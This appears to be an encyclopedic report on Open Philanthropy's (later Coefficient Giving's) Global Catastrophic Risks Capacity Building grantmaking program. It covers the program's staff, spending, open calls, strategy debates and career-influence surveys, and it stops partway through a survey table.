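# Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building program: its open calls, strategy reviews and results

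## The team, its budget and its open calls

The Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building program is a grantmaking program of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of severe harm to people worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI. The program funds courses, fellowships, conferences, student groups, media and individual career changes, in the hope that more people will take up work on these risks and do it well.

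For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked mainly with one donor, Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. On November 18, 2025, it announced that it was changing its name to Coefficient Giving to reflect its work with other donors, who had supplied more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that so far in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to the same press release, the organization had given more than $4 billion in total since 2014. It also turned its programs into funds that outside donors can join, which later made the team's published totals confusing.

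Capacity building is work that increases the number, skill and connections of people working on a problem, such as an online AI safety course from the training organization BlueDot Impact. Direct work addresses the problem itself, as an academic lab does when it researches how to keep AI systems under control. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* (2024), by Eli Rose and Asya Bergal, tells applicants that the team is unlikely to fund a lab's research in general but may fund a training program or an event that the lab hosts. Rose and Bergal say that the distinction can be unclear, and they expect many grants to include some of both.

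The usual argument for funding courses instead of research is that courses have a multiplier effect. Asya Bergal gives a simple version in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). If you spend a little time getting an equally talented friend to enter the field for life, you have almost doubled what you would have contributed alone. Bergal calls this the naive case. It depends on how good your own direct work would have been and on whether anyone can reliably change another person's career.

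### Leaders and names

Nick Beckstead ran this area of grantmaking part-time until early 2019, when Claire Zabel took it over. Zabel wrote in a March 2022 update on the team's work that Bastian Stern and Eli Rose had joined by the end of 2020 and Bergal in 2021. Bergal at first spent half the week on grants for technical AI safety research and later moved to capacity building full-time.

Zabel gave up the lead after about five years. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, announced the decision in early 2024 in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* and made Rose interim lead during a search for a permanent one. Rose was still there in 2026, listed as Program Director for GCR Capacity Building in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, a page about one of the new funds. Zabel also stayed with the funder and, according to Coefficient Giving's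 2026 hiring notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, now leads a separate team for projects that matter most if transformative AI arrives soon. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

The team has had at least three names. In March 2022 Zabel called it the Longtermist EA Movement-Building team. EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. On its website, Open Philanthropy used the name Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), which its *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* page still gave as the former name in spring 2024. The page doesn't date the change, but Berger was using the present name by early 2024, so the change probably came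 in the two years after Zabel's update.

When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, the team's members and structure stayed the same. In a forum post that day, Coefficient Giving explained that the program's work would now be divided between two funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund would cover AI-focused work, and the GCR Opportunities Fund would cover work that cuts across different risks, including support for the effective altruism community.

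### How much the team spends

Zabel published the team's commitments up to March 2022, and Bergal gave a figure for 2025.

| Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about $17 million | Zabel |
| 2020 | about $26 million | Zabel |
| 2021 | about $60 million | Zabel |
| January to March 2022 | over $65 million | Zabel |
| 2025 | over $150 million | Bergal |

Zabel noted that a few unusually large grants had pushed up the 2022 figure and that key terms of some were still unsettled. A small part of the total was also going to regranting programs, which pass money on to others, so that money had not yet reached its final recipients.

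Open Philanthropy has not published annual totals for the team for 2022, 2023 or 2024, but running totals on its website allow rough estimates. In spring 2024, it counted more than 1,080 grants and $350 million since the program began. By mid-2025, its *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* page listed more than 1,310 grants and $500 million, which suggests about 230 grants and $150 million in a little over a year. The total for 2019 to 2021 is about $103 million, which leaves roughly $250 million for January 2022 to spring 2024, less whatever the funder spent in this area before 2019. These estimates are based on rounded-down figures, and the website may have recorded grants some time after the team committed to them.

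Coefficient Giving reported $168 million in commitments for 2024 across technical AI safety, security and field-building, but did not separate out this team's share (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

By March 2026 the team had 11 staff. Bergal described it as one of three major teams working on AI risk at the funder, with a third of the people who make AI grants there. The funder as a whole recommended more than $1 billion in 2025, so capacity building accounted for very roughly 15% of it. A good deal of that goes to established organizations. Bergal named the biggest grantees as:

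- MATS, a research mentorship program in AI safety
- the Centre for Effective Altruism
- Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, California
- BlueDot
- LISA, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in London
- Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI
- the careers adviser 80,000 Hours
- events run by the research nonprofit FAR.AI
- a number of university groups

In mid-2025, the program's page listed more than 1,310 grants and $500 million. Coefficient Giving's 2026 page for the GCR Opportunities Fund, which has the same program director, lists more than 250 grants and $400 million. The new page describes a fund for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, so its lower totals probably exclude the AI-focused grants that were in the program's earlier count.

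That explains why the number of grants fell, but it explains the dollar amounts less well. If the 250 grants were what remained of the old list, the roughly 1,000 grants no longer on it would have been worth only about $100 million, or $100,000 each. Many of the team's grants are small awards to individuals, but its AI grantees include some of its largest grantees. The new fund's total therefore probably includes grants that the old program never counted, or grants made since mid-2025. Coefficient Giving has not published a reconciliation, and neither total reliably measures what this team has spent on AI.

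### The two calls of August 2024

An open call is a public invitation to apply for grants, also known as a request for proposals. The team had several running by March 2022, having decided that its time was scarcer than its money. These calls covered outreach projects, new university courses, early-career funding and undergraduate scholarships. By spring 2024 the team also had a fellowship for university group organizers and a fund for translating web content on AI safety and related topics.

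In August 2024 Rose and Bergal replaced the 2021 outreach call with two calls that have no deadline. The 2021 call had focused on engaging young people and on producing or distributing content. One of the new calls is for building capacity to deal with transformative AI, and the other is for programs and events on a wider set of topics. Projects that would have suited the 2021 call but suit neither new one can still go through the team's general application.

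The AI call aims to help new people start working on AI risk (including people from outside computer science), to support those already doing so, and to improve public discussion of the benefits and dangers of transformative AI. It covers fields including technical alignment research, the evaluation and forecasting of AI models, governance and policy, information security, and the economics of AI.

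**Training and mentorship** covers fellowships, internships, courses and bootcamps. The team had already funded BlueDot's online courses on technical AI safety and AI governance, MATS's in-person research and seminar programs in Berkeley, and ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps in Europe. It had funded a number of such programs in technical alignment research and was open to new ones, but Rose and Bergal thought other areas might be relatively neglected, such as compute governance (regulating AI through the chips it needs) and security for the most advanced models. One of their hypothetical projects is an online course for software engineers who want to move into information security.

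**Events.** The team had funded few events on AI. The one example it gives is a 2023 alignment workshop in New Orleans hosted by FAR.AI. Rose and Bergal were most interested in events that introduce newcomers to experienced people, reach a new audience, or give people in a line of work their first place to meet. They also wanted events that bring together people who disagree, such as a conference for the AI safety and AI ethics fields. Their suggestions also included a retreat for law students and a conference for economists.

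Groups that meet regularly, in person or online, qualify whether their members share a city or a profession. Open Philanthropy cites AI Safety Tokyo as an existing example. University groups have to use a separate application.

**Resources and media.** Books, newsletters, videos, podcasts and teaching materials are eligible. Suggested projects include a documentary series on the arguments for and against the idea that powerful AI systems might scheme against their developers, and an online magazine that explains new safety research to a wider readership.

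The call also has a catch-all category for discussion platforms, career advice, shared offices and almost anything else that builds capacity for work on AI risk. It excludes direct work unless the project has a substantial capacity-building element. The team asks applicants whose projects also fit another team's call, particularly the one for AI governance and policy, to apply there instead, and staff may transfer applications themselves. Individuals and organizations may apply for part-time or full-time projects, with funding ranging from a small personal grant to several years of support for an organization.

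In a second, shorter and looser call, Open Philanthropy invited applications for programs and events on effective altruism, global catastrophic risks, biosecurity, forecasting and "AI for epistemics", which means using AI to help people reason better and find out what is true. Eligible formats include scholarships, fellowships, residencies, courses, conferences and retreats, online or in person, for people at any career stage. The call is open to both one-off projects and permanent organizations.

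Examples of funded projects include Condor Camp, a summer program for Brazilian students interested in existential risk, and the Research Scholars Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which supported early-career researchers. They also include Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference series; Future Forum, a conference on emerging technology; and a workshop on AI and epistemics whose organizers came from New York University and three forecasting and AI organizations.

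This call has no category for media or regular meetups. A book about biosecurity, for example, would have to go through the general application, although books about AI risk have their own call. Open Philanthropy preferred applicants to submit proposals for AI-focused events through the AI call, but told them that choosing the wrong call was unlikely to affect the outcome. Proposals for new university courses go through a separate call.

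The application process is the same under both calls. Applicants fill in a form about themselves, any organization they have, and the activities they want funded, and can ask for a faster decision. Staff assess applications as they come in and may send follow-up questions. In 2024 they expected to decide most cases within eight weeks if the applicant answered promptly, but the calls contain no record of how often the team met this target. In both calls, the team told applicants who were unsure whether they qualified to err on the side of applying.

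### The smaller calls, and what is open in late 2026

Three more specialized calls run alongside these two. Career development and transition funding goes to individuals who want to prepare for or move into work on catastrophic risks. A March 2026 listing, *Career Development and Transition Funding*, says the funding can pay for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and professional certificates, and is open to people anywhere in the world at any career stage. University group funding supports student groups and their organizers. By mid-2025, it had replaced the older organizer fellowship on the team's list of calls, and the translation fund was no longer on the list. Course development grants pay for new university courses.

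Both 2024 calls appear to still be open. The programs-and-events call was accepting applications on a rolling basis in February 2026, and the AI call was in August. In a July 2026 update, Coefficient Giving also listed career transition funding and support for group organizers as available. It is less clear whether course development grants are still available, since they aren't on that list and the last clear sign of them is from mid-2025.

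The AI call has hardly changed in two years. Coefficient Giving's current text of *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* has the same aims, categories and exclusions, and nearly all the same examples. One of those examples, ML4Good's bootcamps, now takes place "around the world" instead of only in Europe. The only change that matters to applicants is a longer wait, with most decisions now expected within three months. Open Philanthropy was still promising eight weeks in September 2025, and Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism* had a three-month target by February 2026, so both targets probably changed that winter.

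Neither call gives a reason. A shortage of staff may be one, since Coefficient Giving called people, not funding, its biggest constraint in its 2026 hiring notice. In September 2026, however, the funder reported making faster decisions across its AI and biosecurity work. That can be consistent with the calls, because a published target is a poor guide to how long the average applicant waits.

That same month the funder opened a very different AI call. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* asks for founders to start ambitious AI safety organizations, and it does not present the project as the capacity building team's. The 2024 call is open to a part-time organizer who wants to run a reading group. Tailwind's smallest grants are $200,000. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the project sets out three sizes:

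- **Pre-seed:** $200,000 to $2 million, to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months.
- **Seed:** $2 million to $20 million, to launch and grow an organization over 18 to 36 months.
- **Scale:** $20 million to $200 million or more, for exceptional founding teams or organizations with a strong record.

This call accepts proposals for direct work, and for-profit companies can apply if they are public-benefit corporations, a legal form that commits a business to a social purpose. Promising candidates submit a proposal and then pitch to staff in a short meeting, after which the funder aims to decide quickly. It does not expect to answer everyone, and it automatically rejects submissions that have no direct bearing on catastrophic risks from AI or that appear to be written by AI.

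## What the team concluded from reviewing its own strategy

Three long pieces by team members explain the team's strategy, but they aren't equally official. Zabel wrote *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022) as head of the team and reported its decisions, but warned that the post mostly gave one person's perspective. Zabel's 2023 essay on recruitment was explicitly not an official position of Open Philanthropy. Bergal's 2026 case for capacity building is also a personal view, though Bergal believes a number of colleagues share it.

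### Creating grants instead of judging them

Zabel used to spend much of the job judging whether projects met the bar, the expected impact per dollar required for funding. By March 2022 the team was spending less time on that question and more on creating open calls. Zabel attributed the change partly to the team knowing its grantees better, since a funder learns much less from its fifth evaluation of an organization than from its first. The team's research, including a survey of people in the field, also suggested that past grants were bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate. Finally, far more money had become available for longtermist work.

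If most proposals will meet the funding bar anyway, another week of checking rarely changes the decision, and staff could spend that week finding something new to fund. Borderline cases take the most time because they are the hardest to decide, but when a grant's expected value is right at the bar, it makes little difference whether it is funded. Zabel acknowledged that further investigation sometimes shows a grant to be excellent or actively harmful, but thought this was rare.

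That works for yes-or-no decisions, but less well for deciding how much to give. In the same update, Zabel estimated that the best tenth of the team's grantmaking did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. With a spread that wide, knowing which grants are at the top would be very useful, at least where those grantees could use more money.

Zabel also said that new projects were starting up faster than before, but that much of the team's work would look a lot less promising if growth in the EA and longtermist community didn't pick up within a year or two. Two years later, in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) estimated that the number of fundable GCR opportunities had been growing by around 50% a year as the community grew, with early signs of a slowdown. That is encouraging, but Berger was counting opportunities across the funder's whole GCR portfolio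 and didn't estimate how much of the growth this team had caused.

### Dollars and hours

In the 2022 update, Zabel also wrote that the team now put time-effectiveness ahead of cost-effectiveness in most cases, even when that meant spending more money. Time-effectiveness is impact per hour of scarce skilled labor, including grantmakers' and grantees' time, while cost-effectiveness is impact per dollar.

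The two measures can rank programs differently. Suppose two hypothetical programs, A and B, produce equal results. A costs $100,000 and takes 1,000 skilled hours, while B costs $400,000 and takes 200. A achieves four times as much per dollar, but B achieves five times as much per hour. To choose between them, a funder has to decide how many dollars an hour of skilled work is worth.

| | Program A | Program B |
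|---|---|---|
| Money | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Skilled hours | 1,000 | 200 |
| Total cost at $200 an hour | $300,000 | $440,000 |
| Total cost at $375 an hour | $475,000 | $475,000 |
| Total cost at $600 an hour | $700,000 | $520,000 |

B costs $300,000 more and saves 800 hours, so the programs tie at $375 an hour. Above that price B is the better choice.

Zabel's real example compared career advice with scholarships. When the team funds 80,000 Hours, each career change takes a moderate amount of money and a lot of an adviser's time. A scholarship takes a lot of money and some of the team's time, but no adviser. Zabel thought scholarships achieved less per dollar and possibly more per hour. The team lacked a trusted exchange rate between hours and dollars, so Zabel treated the new measure as a rule of thumb about whether time or money usually matters more.

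The new measure may not have changed many decisions. Ben Pace, a commenter, took the post to mean that the scholarships would fail a cost-effectiveness test and pass only when judged by time. Zabel disagreed, saying the team would fund at least many of them on cost-effectiveness alone, because they still beat the least valuable grant it expected to make, and 80,000 Hours couldn't absorb unlimited money. The measure had more to do with the standard the team held itself to and how it set priorities. Zabel thought it could matter more to someone choosing a project. For example, mentoring a few people while earning a low salary might achieve more per dollar but less per hour than a large advertising campaign for a good piece of writing.

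### Mistakes made and mistakes feared

Zabel took responsibility for most of the team's mistakes, and thought most of them came from reacting too slowly. In Zabel's view, the team should have hired more people sooner, accepted less certainty about each of them, and been more willing to part ways with them. It should also have moved earlier from evaluating grants to creating opportunities. Zabel also thought she had asked grantees for too much information for too long, and had been too reluctant to push for promising bets with little evidence behind them, partly because she feared embarrassment if they went badly.

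The advice on hiring was meant for a team that had been unusually cautious. In the comments, Zabel said inexperienced founders usually need to hear the opposite, because they tend to assume giving someone a job means the job will get done. Hiring quickly makes more sense when the work is well defined and easy to check, and the manager is experienced and prepared to fire people.

Berger's review supports the admission about hiring. Across all the funder's GCR work, grantmaking grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of program staff only doubled. Berger concluded that the organization had hired too slowly and been slow to give newer people a chance to lead.

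Zabel also worried that the team might later make two mistakes. One was measurability bias, a preference for work that produces impressive figures, such as a video with a huge audience or a program with thousands of participants. This bias could draw money away from slower, more targeted help for a few exceptionally promising people, which Zabel tended to favor on reflection. Hiring would make the problem worse, since a manager who can't know every project has to rely more on metrics.

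Zabel also worried about motivated reasoning. Some researchers, including people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that catastrophe from AI was very likely and that most or all research on preventing it had little hope of success. Zabel found large parts of their case sensible but also frightening and demotivating, and suspected that this might lead to underestimating the danger. Planning for the futures in which your work matters most can be reasonable, but someone who ignores the bleaker futures might miss a difficult way to help, or do harm in them without noticing.

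One safeguard would be to fund criticism. When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would fund critics of EA and longtermism, Zabel welcomed the idea. But she said a suitable applicant would understand both deeply and accept the goal of doing as much good as possible, which would rule out critics who object to that goal.

### When the money shrank

The update assumed that money would stay plentiful. Eight months later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks through the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's own available assets also fell by about half during 2022, although they later recovered about half of the loss. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants, including this team's.

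In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained how the organization set a higher bar for funding. He had team leads rank nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, merged the rankings into one list and divided it into tiers. About 40% of the organization's longtermist grantmaking, by dollars, fell in the top four tiers, which it would still fund. Another 30% or so fell in tier five, which it would fund under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% of the dollars would have met the new bar. He said this didn't make the other 45% bad grants, and he did not say how the capacity building team's grants compared with those for AI research or biosecurity.

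The drop in funding also changes the dollar value of an hour of skilled work. Berger wrote that the organization had wrongly expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars, and that the fund's collapse more than halved expected future funding for the field. Under the organization's usual assumption about diminishing returns, halving the money doubles what the next dollar can achieve. If an hour of skilled work is still as useful as before, it is worth half as many dollars. In the invented example, a funder that valued an hour at $600 would now value it at $300 and would switch from B to A.

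Open Philanthropy still considered time, however. Under Karnofsky's new rules, one condition for funding a tier-five grant was that it shouldn't take too much staff time to investigate.

In 2024 Berger said Open Philanthropy would keep the higher bar and try to roughly double its GCR spending, while avoiding what Berger called the "rashness and profligacy" of some funding in the FTX years. One example was Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford that Open Philanthropy had helped buy, partly to reduce the cost and logistical work of running events. The grant no longer met the bar, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell. Berger didn't think it was a big problem in itself for a grant to fall below a later bar, but regretted not objecting to this one at the time, because the building became a symbol of hypocrisy and harmed people who had nothing to do with it.

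These revisions came from the funder's leadership. The team does not appear to have published an update to its 2022 strategy, so it's unclear how much weight it now gives to time over money.

### Recruiting people without effective altruism

In *EA and Longtermism*, Zabel (2023) proposed that people recruiting for work on existential risks (those that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential) should talk more about the risks and less about EA or longtermism. The essay began as a memo for a retreat in July 2022.

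Many people in the field had first taken up EA's principles, then become convinced that the far future matters enormously, and then turned to AI or engineered pandemics. Zabel doubted that anyone starting from scratch would design recruitment that way. If you think a catastrophe could soon kill you and everyone you love, you have reason enough to work on preventing it, whatever you think about the far future. AI's visible progress and COVID-19 had also made this argument easier to believe than it had been ten years earlier.

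Zabel worried that the longer route was losing good people who found it too philosophical or too utilitarian. It also seemed slightly dishonest to introduce people to EA as an open question while hoping they would reach a particular answer. Some EAs working on global health or animal welfare felt that the focus on existential risk was damaging their reputations and crowding them out of shared events.

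The main evidence against the proposal was how people had entered the field. Zabel knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risks who had joined because of the existential-risk argument alone, though this was less true by 2023. A surprisingly large share had come through EA, even given how heavily recruiters had relied on it. It's hard to draw much from this comparison, since the direct approach had been tried far less. Zabel wanted to shift a medium amount of effort to the direct approach for a few years, while keeping the EA route strong.

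Most commenters on Zabel's essay were friendly, but one, OllieBase, pointed out that people have a reason not to disagree publicly with a funder. OllieBase also worried about settling on a message too early. If EAs in the early 2010s had promoted only donations to effective charities, they might have taken much longer to notice risks from AI. Jelle Donders made a similar argument about individuals, that someone recruited to work on one risk may be less likely to switch problems when the evidence changes than someone who joined to find the most important problem. NickLaing doubted that fear of extinction would hold people's commitment for long without a deeper philosophy behind it.

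Other objections concerned honesty. JBentham thought it could also be dishonest to recruit people with arguments that the recruiters don't find the most compelling. Arepo complained that Zabel blurred existential risk with global catastrophic risk. In Arepo's view, recruiters would tell people that they and their families might die, and then show little interest in disasters that killed 90% of humanity rather than everyone.

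In November 2023, *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (Barnes, 2023) listed the team's change of name to GCR Capacity Building among several signs from about the previous six months that EA organizations were dropping the language of longtermism. That dates the renaming to roughly the middle or second half of 2023. Barnes guessed that concerns about public relations explained almost all of these changes, and thought the new language left out things that matter to longtermists. For them, a disaster that kills 99% of people is very different from one that kills everyone, if the survivors recover. They also care whether a surviving civilization achieves 1% of its potential or 99%, which preventing a catastrophe doesn't determine.

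Zabel replied that it mostly wasn't about public relations. Zabel's evidence, included in Barnes's thread, was that an earlier version of the essay was circulating in summer 2022, before FTX collapsed. The collapse therefore can't have been the original reason, although it could still have affected when Zabel published or when the team changed its name. Zabel added that a growing belief that transformative AI would come soon had strengthened the preference for "GCR". Berger gave a similar explanation for renaming the funder's whole longtermist portfolio in 2023, saying that risks from AI and biology weren't only long-term issues.

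Nobody in either discussion had good data on which message recruits better people. David Moss, who worked on message testing at the research organization Rethink Priorities, wrote in Barnes's thread that no study he knew of had tested the question directly, and that such tests often have surprising results. By 2026, Bergal had the impression that newcomers more often encountered AI safety directly instead of through EA. Zabel has since agreed that the shift away from EA went too far.

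### The multiplier argument

In the 2026 essay, Bergal addressed a different problem, which was that the team was much more excited about capacity building than the people it hoped would do the work. Bergal spent most of the essay using the team's surveys and individual stories to examine one of the two premises behind the multiplier argument, that someone can reliably change other people's careers.

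The argument depends on your chance of success and on whether the person would have joined anyway. As a hypothetical example, suppose recruiting a friend takes half a year away from your direct work, and the friend would then do equally good work for 20 years. The effort is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 2.5% (0.5 / 20). If the friend would have joined anyway two years later, you gain only two years of work, and the chance has to be above 25%.

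That second case isn't unusual. Julian Hazell, an AI governance grantmaker whom Bergal quoted in support, says a career grant from the funder and a fellowship started his career much faster, but he would probably have found the field eventually. The simple version of the argument also leaves out the value of the friend's current work, which the world loses if they switch. One commenter asked why somebody with a decade's experience of feeding homeless people should move to AI safety.

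Bergal's most contentious claim is that many of the marginal hires at organizations such as METR, Apollo, Redwood and Anthropic's safety teams could found a capacity-building organization or join one early, and would have more impact there. A marginal hire is someone the organization would lose relatively little by not hiring. Suitable people would have some mix of entrepreneurial, social, operational and communication skills. Bergal thought programs and events could change people's careers without being exceptionally good, but that most people who write or make videos should expect a small audience.

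Bergal offered this as an intuition, with no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Bergal also thought the gap had narrowed among Open Philanthropy's own grants. In 2021, capacity-building grants had seemed several times, perhaps ten times, as impactful as technical safety grants, but the technical opportunities had since improved significantly.

Bergal asked four people outside the field for their views. Hazell would move a decent number of researchers and policy staff into capacity building, and Trevor Levin, also a grantmaker at the funder, endorsed the essay. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, agreed that the work was underrated but put more emphasis on researchers doing some of it alongside their research. That fits Zabel's observation in the 2022 update that good direct work also helps recruit people, since a new idea opens up questions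 for others to study and a new organization creates jobs.

Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, was the most reserved. Shlegeris didn't know how many marginal hires could found or lead such an organization, but thought that those who could should strongly consider it. This is some support for Bergal's view, but it isn't independent. Two of the four work for the same funder, and the other two lead an organization that received about $20 million from it in 2021 and 2022, according to a list of grants that Haydn Belfield posted under Karnofsky's announcement.

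### Whether newcomers will have time to matter

Capacity building takes time to produce results, so the case for it depends on how long human work will remain useful. A commenter on Bergal's essay who expected very powerful AI in 2028 guessed that about half of the people starting in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with the best AI systems at research. On that view, funders should already be giving less priority to people at the earliest stages.

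Another commenter replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that more comes from helping people understand the situation and respond to it. The first commenter agreed that the objection applied much less to policy and communications. But newcomers who can't contribute to research may still struggle to find mentors and collaborators.

When a third reader asked about timelines, Bergal answered that short timelines are somewhat of a problem for work with high-school students. Among most other groups, Bergal had often seen people, including some university students, go from first getting involved to doing useful work in under a year. That would make most capacity building worthwhile even if transformative AI arrives very soon.

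The speed does help, but it is evidence about newcomers in recent years, and the objection is that AI systems are raising the standard for useful research while newcomers train. In the invented example, suppose only three useful years remain, and recruiting and training take half of that time. The friend then contributes a year and a half, and the effort needs about a 33% chance of success instead of 2.5%. Good programs might still manage that, but weak ones would be much less likely to.

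Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from fast AI progress and thought the field should start developing people and projects right away. Anthropic employees and other new donors may soon bring far more money into AI safety, and the people and projects needed to spend it well take time to develop. Commenters also asked whether these programs supply AI companies with talent, a question critics have disputed at more length.

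### Still short of grantmakers

The funder had the same problem with its own staff. In March 2024, Berger expected to make ten to fifteen GCR hires from one recruitment round and hoped the year's hiring would let staffing catch up with the opportunities. In its 2026 hiring post, Coefficient Giving sought at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists across five GCR teams, including capacity building. It planned to make around $1 billion in GCR grants that year and said it had more promising opportunities than its staff could evaluate and act on.

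The average grantmaker at Coefficient Giving is responsible for at least $10 million a year, and the organization said many handle far more in their first year. The capacity building team's 2025 grants came to about $14 million per staff member.

Some of this shortage comes from the kind of grantmaking the funder has chosen. In 2022, Zabel noted that scholarships took more of the team's time per dollar than a grant to 80,000 Hours did. Coefficient Giving now also wants grantmakers to identify missing projects, find founders for them and help create new organizations, which takes more work than renewing an existing grant. The funder could probably spend $1 billion with fewer people by making larger grants to organizations it already knows.

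## What the team's surveys of the field found

In 2020 and 2023, the team surveyed several hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had shaped their careers. Their answers provide much of the evidence for the team's view that groups, courses and events bring people into the field.

### Who took the 2020 survey

Rose and Zabel ran the first survey, which was invitation-only, between September and November 2020. They asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to suggest people whose careers looked especially valuable and had come to look more valuable since mid-2017. As a rough test, an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep the person from being permanently barred from the field. Zabel then adjusted the list.

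The team invited 242 people to take a survey of about three hours and offered each of them $200. About 90% (217) responded, which leaves little room for bias in who chose to answer, but the choice of whom to invite could still have biased the results. Some of the advisers worked at organizations that the survey covered. The respondents were also an unusual group. Rose (2021) reported in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and that they were much more engaged with effective altruism than people who took the movement's open survey that year.

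### Turning answers into impact points

Respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background, and picked the four most important items. After that, they saw a list of 34 organizations, pieces of writing and meeting places connected with EA, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them.

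Rose and Zabel converted the ratings into "impact points". An item got 1 point from each person it had slightly helped, 3 from each it had helped, and 10 from each it had helped a lot. Hindrances subtracted the same amounts. In a second version, they multiplied each person's points by a weight, their advisers' best guess at the value of that person's career. If someone with a weight of 50 gave an organization 10 points, that added 500 to its total, as much as the same rating from ten people with a weight of 5.

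They also counted how often an item appeared among people's top four factors, how many people mentioned it in their free-text answers, and how often people chose it as one of the three most helpful items on the list. Rose saw flaws in all four measures and recommended weighting them about equally.

Open Philanthropy's own ranking differed most between the measures. It came first or second when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered without one. Rose told readers to mostly ignore its high ranking, because respondents may have been crediting it for other items it funded, and they knew it was running the survey and could see their names. Local groups ranked higher without the list, coming first or joint first, than with it, where they came fourth or seventh.

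### What people credited in 2020

Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought it plausible that a few efforts had achieved more than 100 times as much as the others. Rose reported a flatter distribution, in which the most successful items got about 40 times as many impact points as the least successful and none got more than 10% of the total. These figures don't account for what each item cost, so they don't conflict with Zabel's later view that the team's grants varied widely in value per dollar.

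Among the 34 items, organizations received 60–70% of the credit, books and other content 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. But the organizations' share depends heavily on what else people can choose. When Rose used the top-four answers and included conversations with particular people, organizations received about 40% and individuals 30%. These shares exclude about 62% of the 867 top-four answers, which fit none of the categories because they named things like a supportive family, an open mind or the EA community in general. Specific organizations therefore made up only about 15% of all the top factors.

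The items that did well on several measures were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Respondents mentioned 66 groups. Rose found that university groups had 64% of all groups' impact points, or 76% after weighting. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone had 44%, or 53% after weighting. These groups were older than many of the others, so they had had more time to influence people. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited, so part of what helped them was the experience of organizing, which an ordinary member wouldn't get.

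Rose thought the gap might mean that groups could achieve much more at universities such as Princeton and MIT. The survey also suggests that many students find the field in other ways, which could explain the gap too. About 7% of respondents, or only about 15 people, had been undergraduates at MIT, compared with 8% each for Oxford and Cambridge, which have nearly three times as many undergraduates. MIT therefore produced more respondents per student than either, without one of the four dominant groups.

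On average, respondents had first heard of EA or related ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age to hear of them. This is weak evidence for recruiting in high schools, since anyone who heard the ideas at 16 and disliked them is unlikely to have received an invitation to the survey.

### The open survey from the same year

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* is a useful comparison because it was open to the whole movement and had roughly ten times as many respondents. Respondents could pick up to three factors that had most increased their ability to do good. The most common choices were personal contacts (38.7%), the 80,000 Hours website (37.1%), the charity evaluator GiveWell (32.1%) and EA groups (25.6%).

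People whom Open Philanthropy hadn't chosen also often credited 80,000 Hours, groups and personal contacts. GiveWell mostly recommends global health charities, which probably explains why it didn't stand out in the team's survey of longtermists. In the open survey, more engaged respondents were more likely to credit groups, personal contacts and EA conferences. The team's respondents were highly engaged, so its results probably overstate how much these matter to the average newcomer.

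Rethink Priorities also asked what had harmed people's involvement in EA. More than half (57.5%) chose none of the options, while 13.2% chose personal contacts and 9.6% chose 80,000 Hours. Personal contacts and 80,000 Hours were the options people chose most often on both questions, perhaps just because more people had come across them. On a related question about staying involved, it warned that people who had a bad experience may have left before the survey, and that others avoid things they expect to dislike. Even if a program helped everyone who used it, expanding it might help the additional people less.

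### The 2023 survey

The team ran a similar survey in 2023. Bergal published the main results in March 2026, although some figures had appeared in a fundraising post in late 2024. The 329 respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and capacity-building organizations, as well as promising people early in their careers. As before, respondents named their top four influences without seeing a list, and 60% named at least one program or organization that the team was funding.

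Each person had four chances to name something the team funded, so the 60% figure is compatible with only about one in five answers being a funded program. If each answer independently had a one-in-five chance of being one, 59% of people would name at least one. Bergal doesn't say how much of each program's budget came from the team, or whether the team was already funding it when it influenced the respondent.

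The late-2024 figures came from another part of the survey, in which people chose their top four from a list. Habryka (2024) published them in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* while raising money for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong. The team had rounded the counts to the nearest five.

| Influence | Named without a list (Bergal) | Chosen from a list (Habryka) |
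|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 (25%) | 90 |
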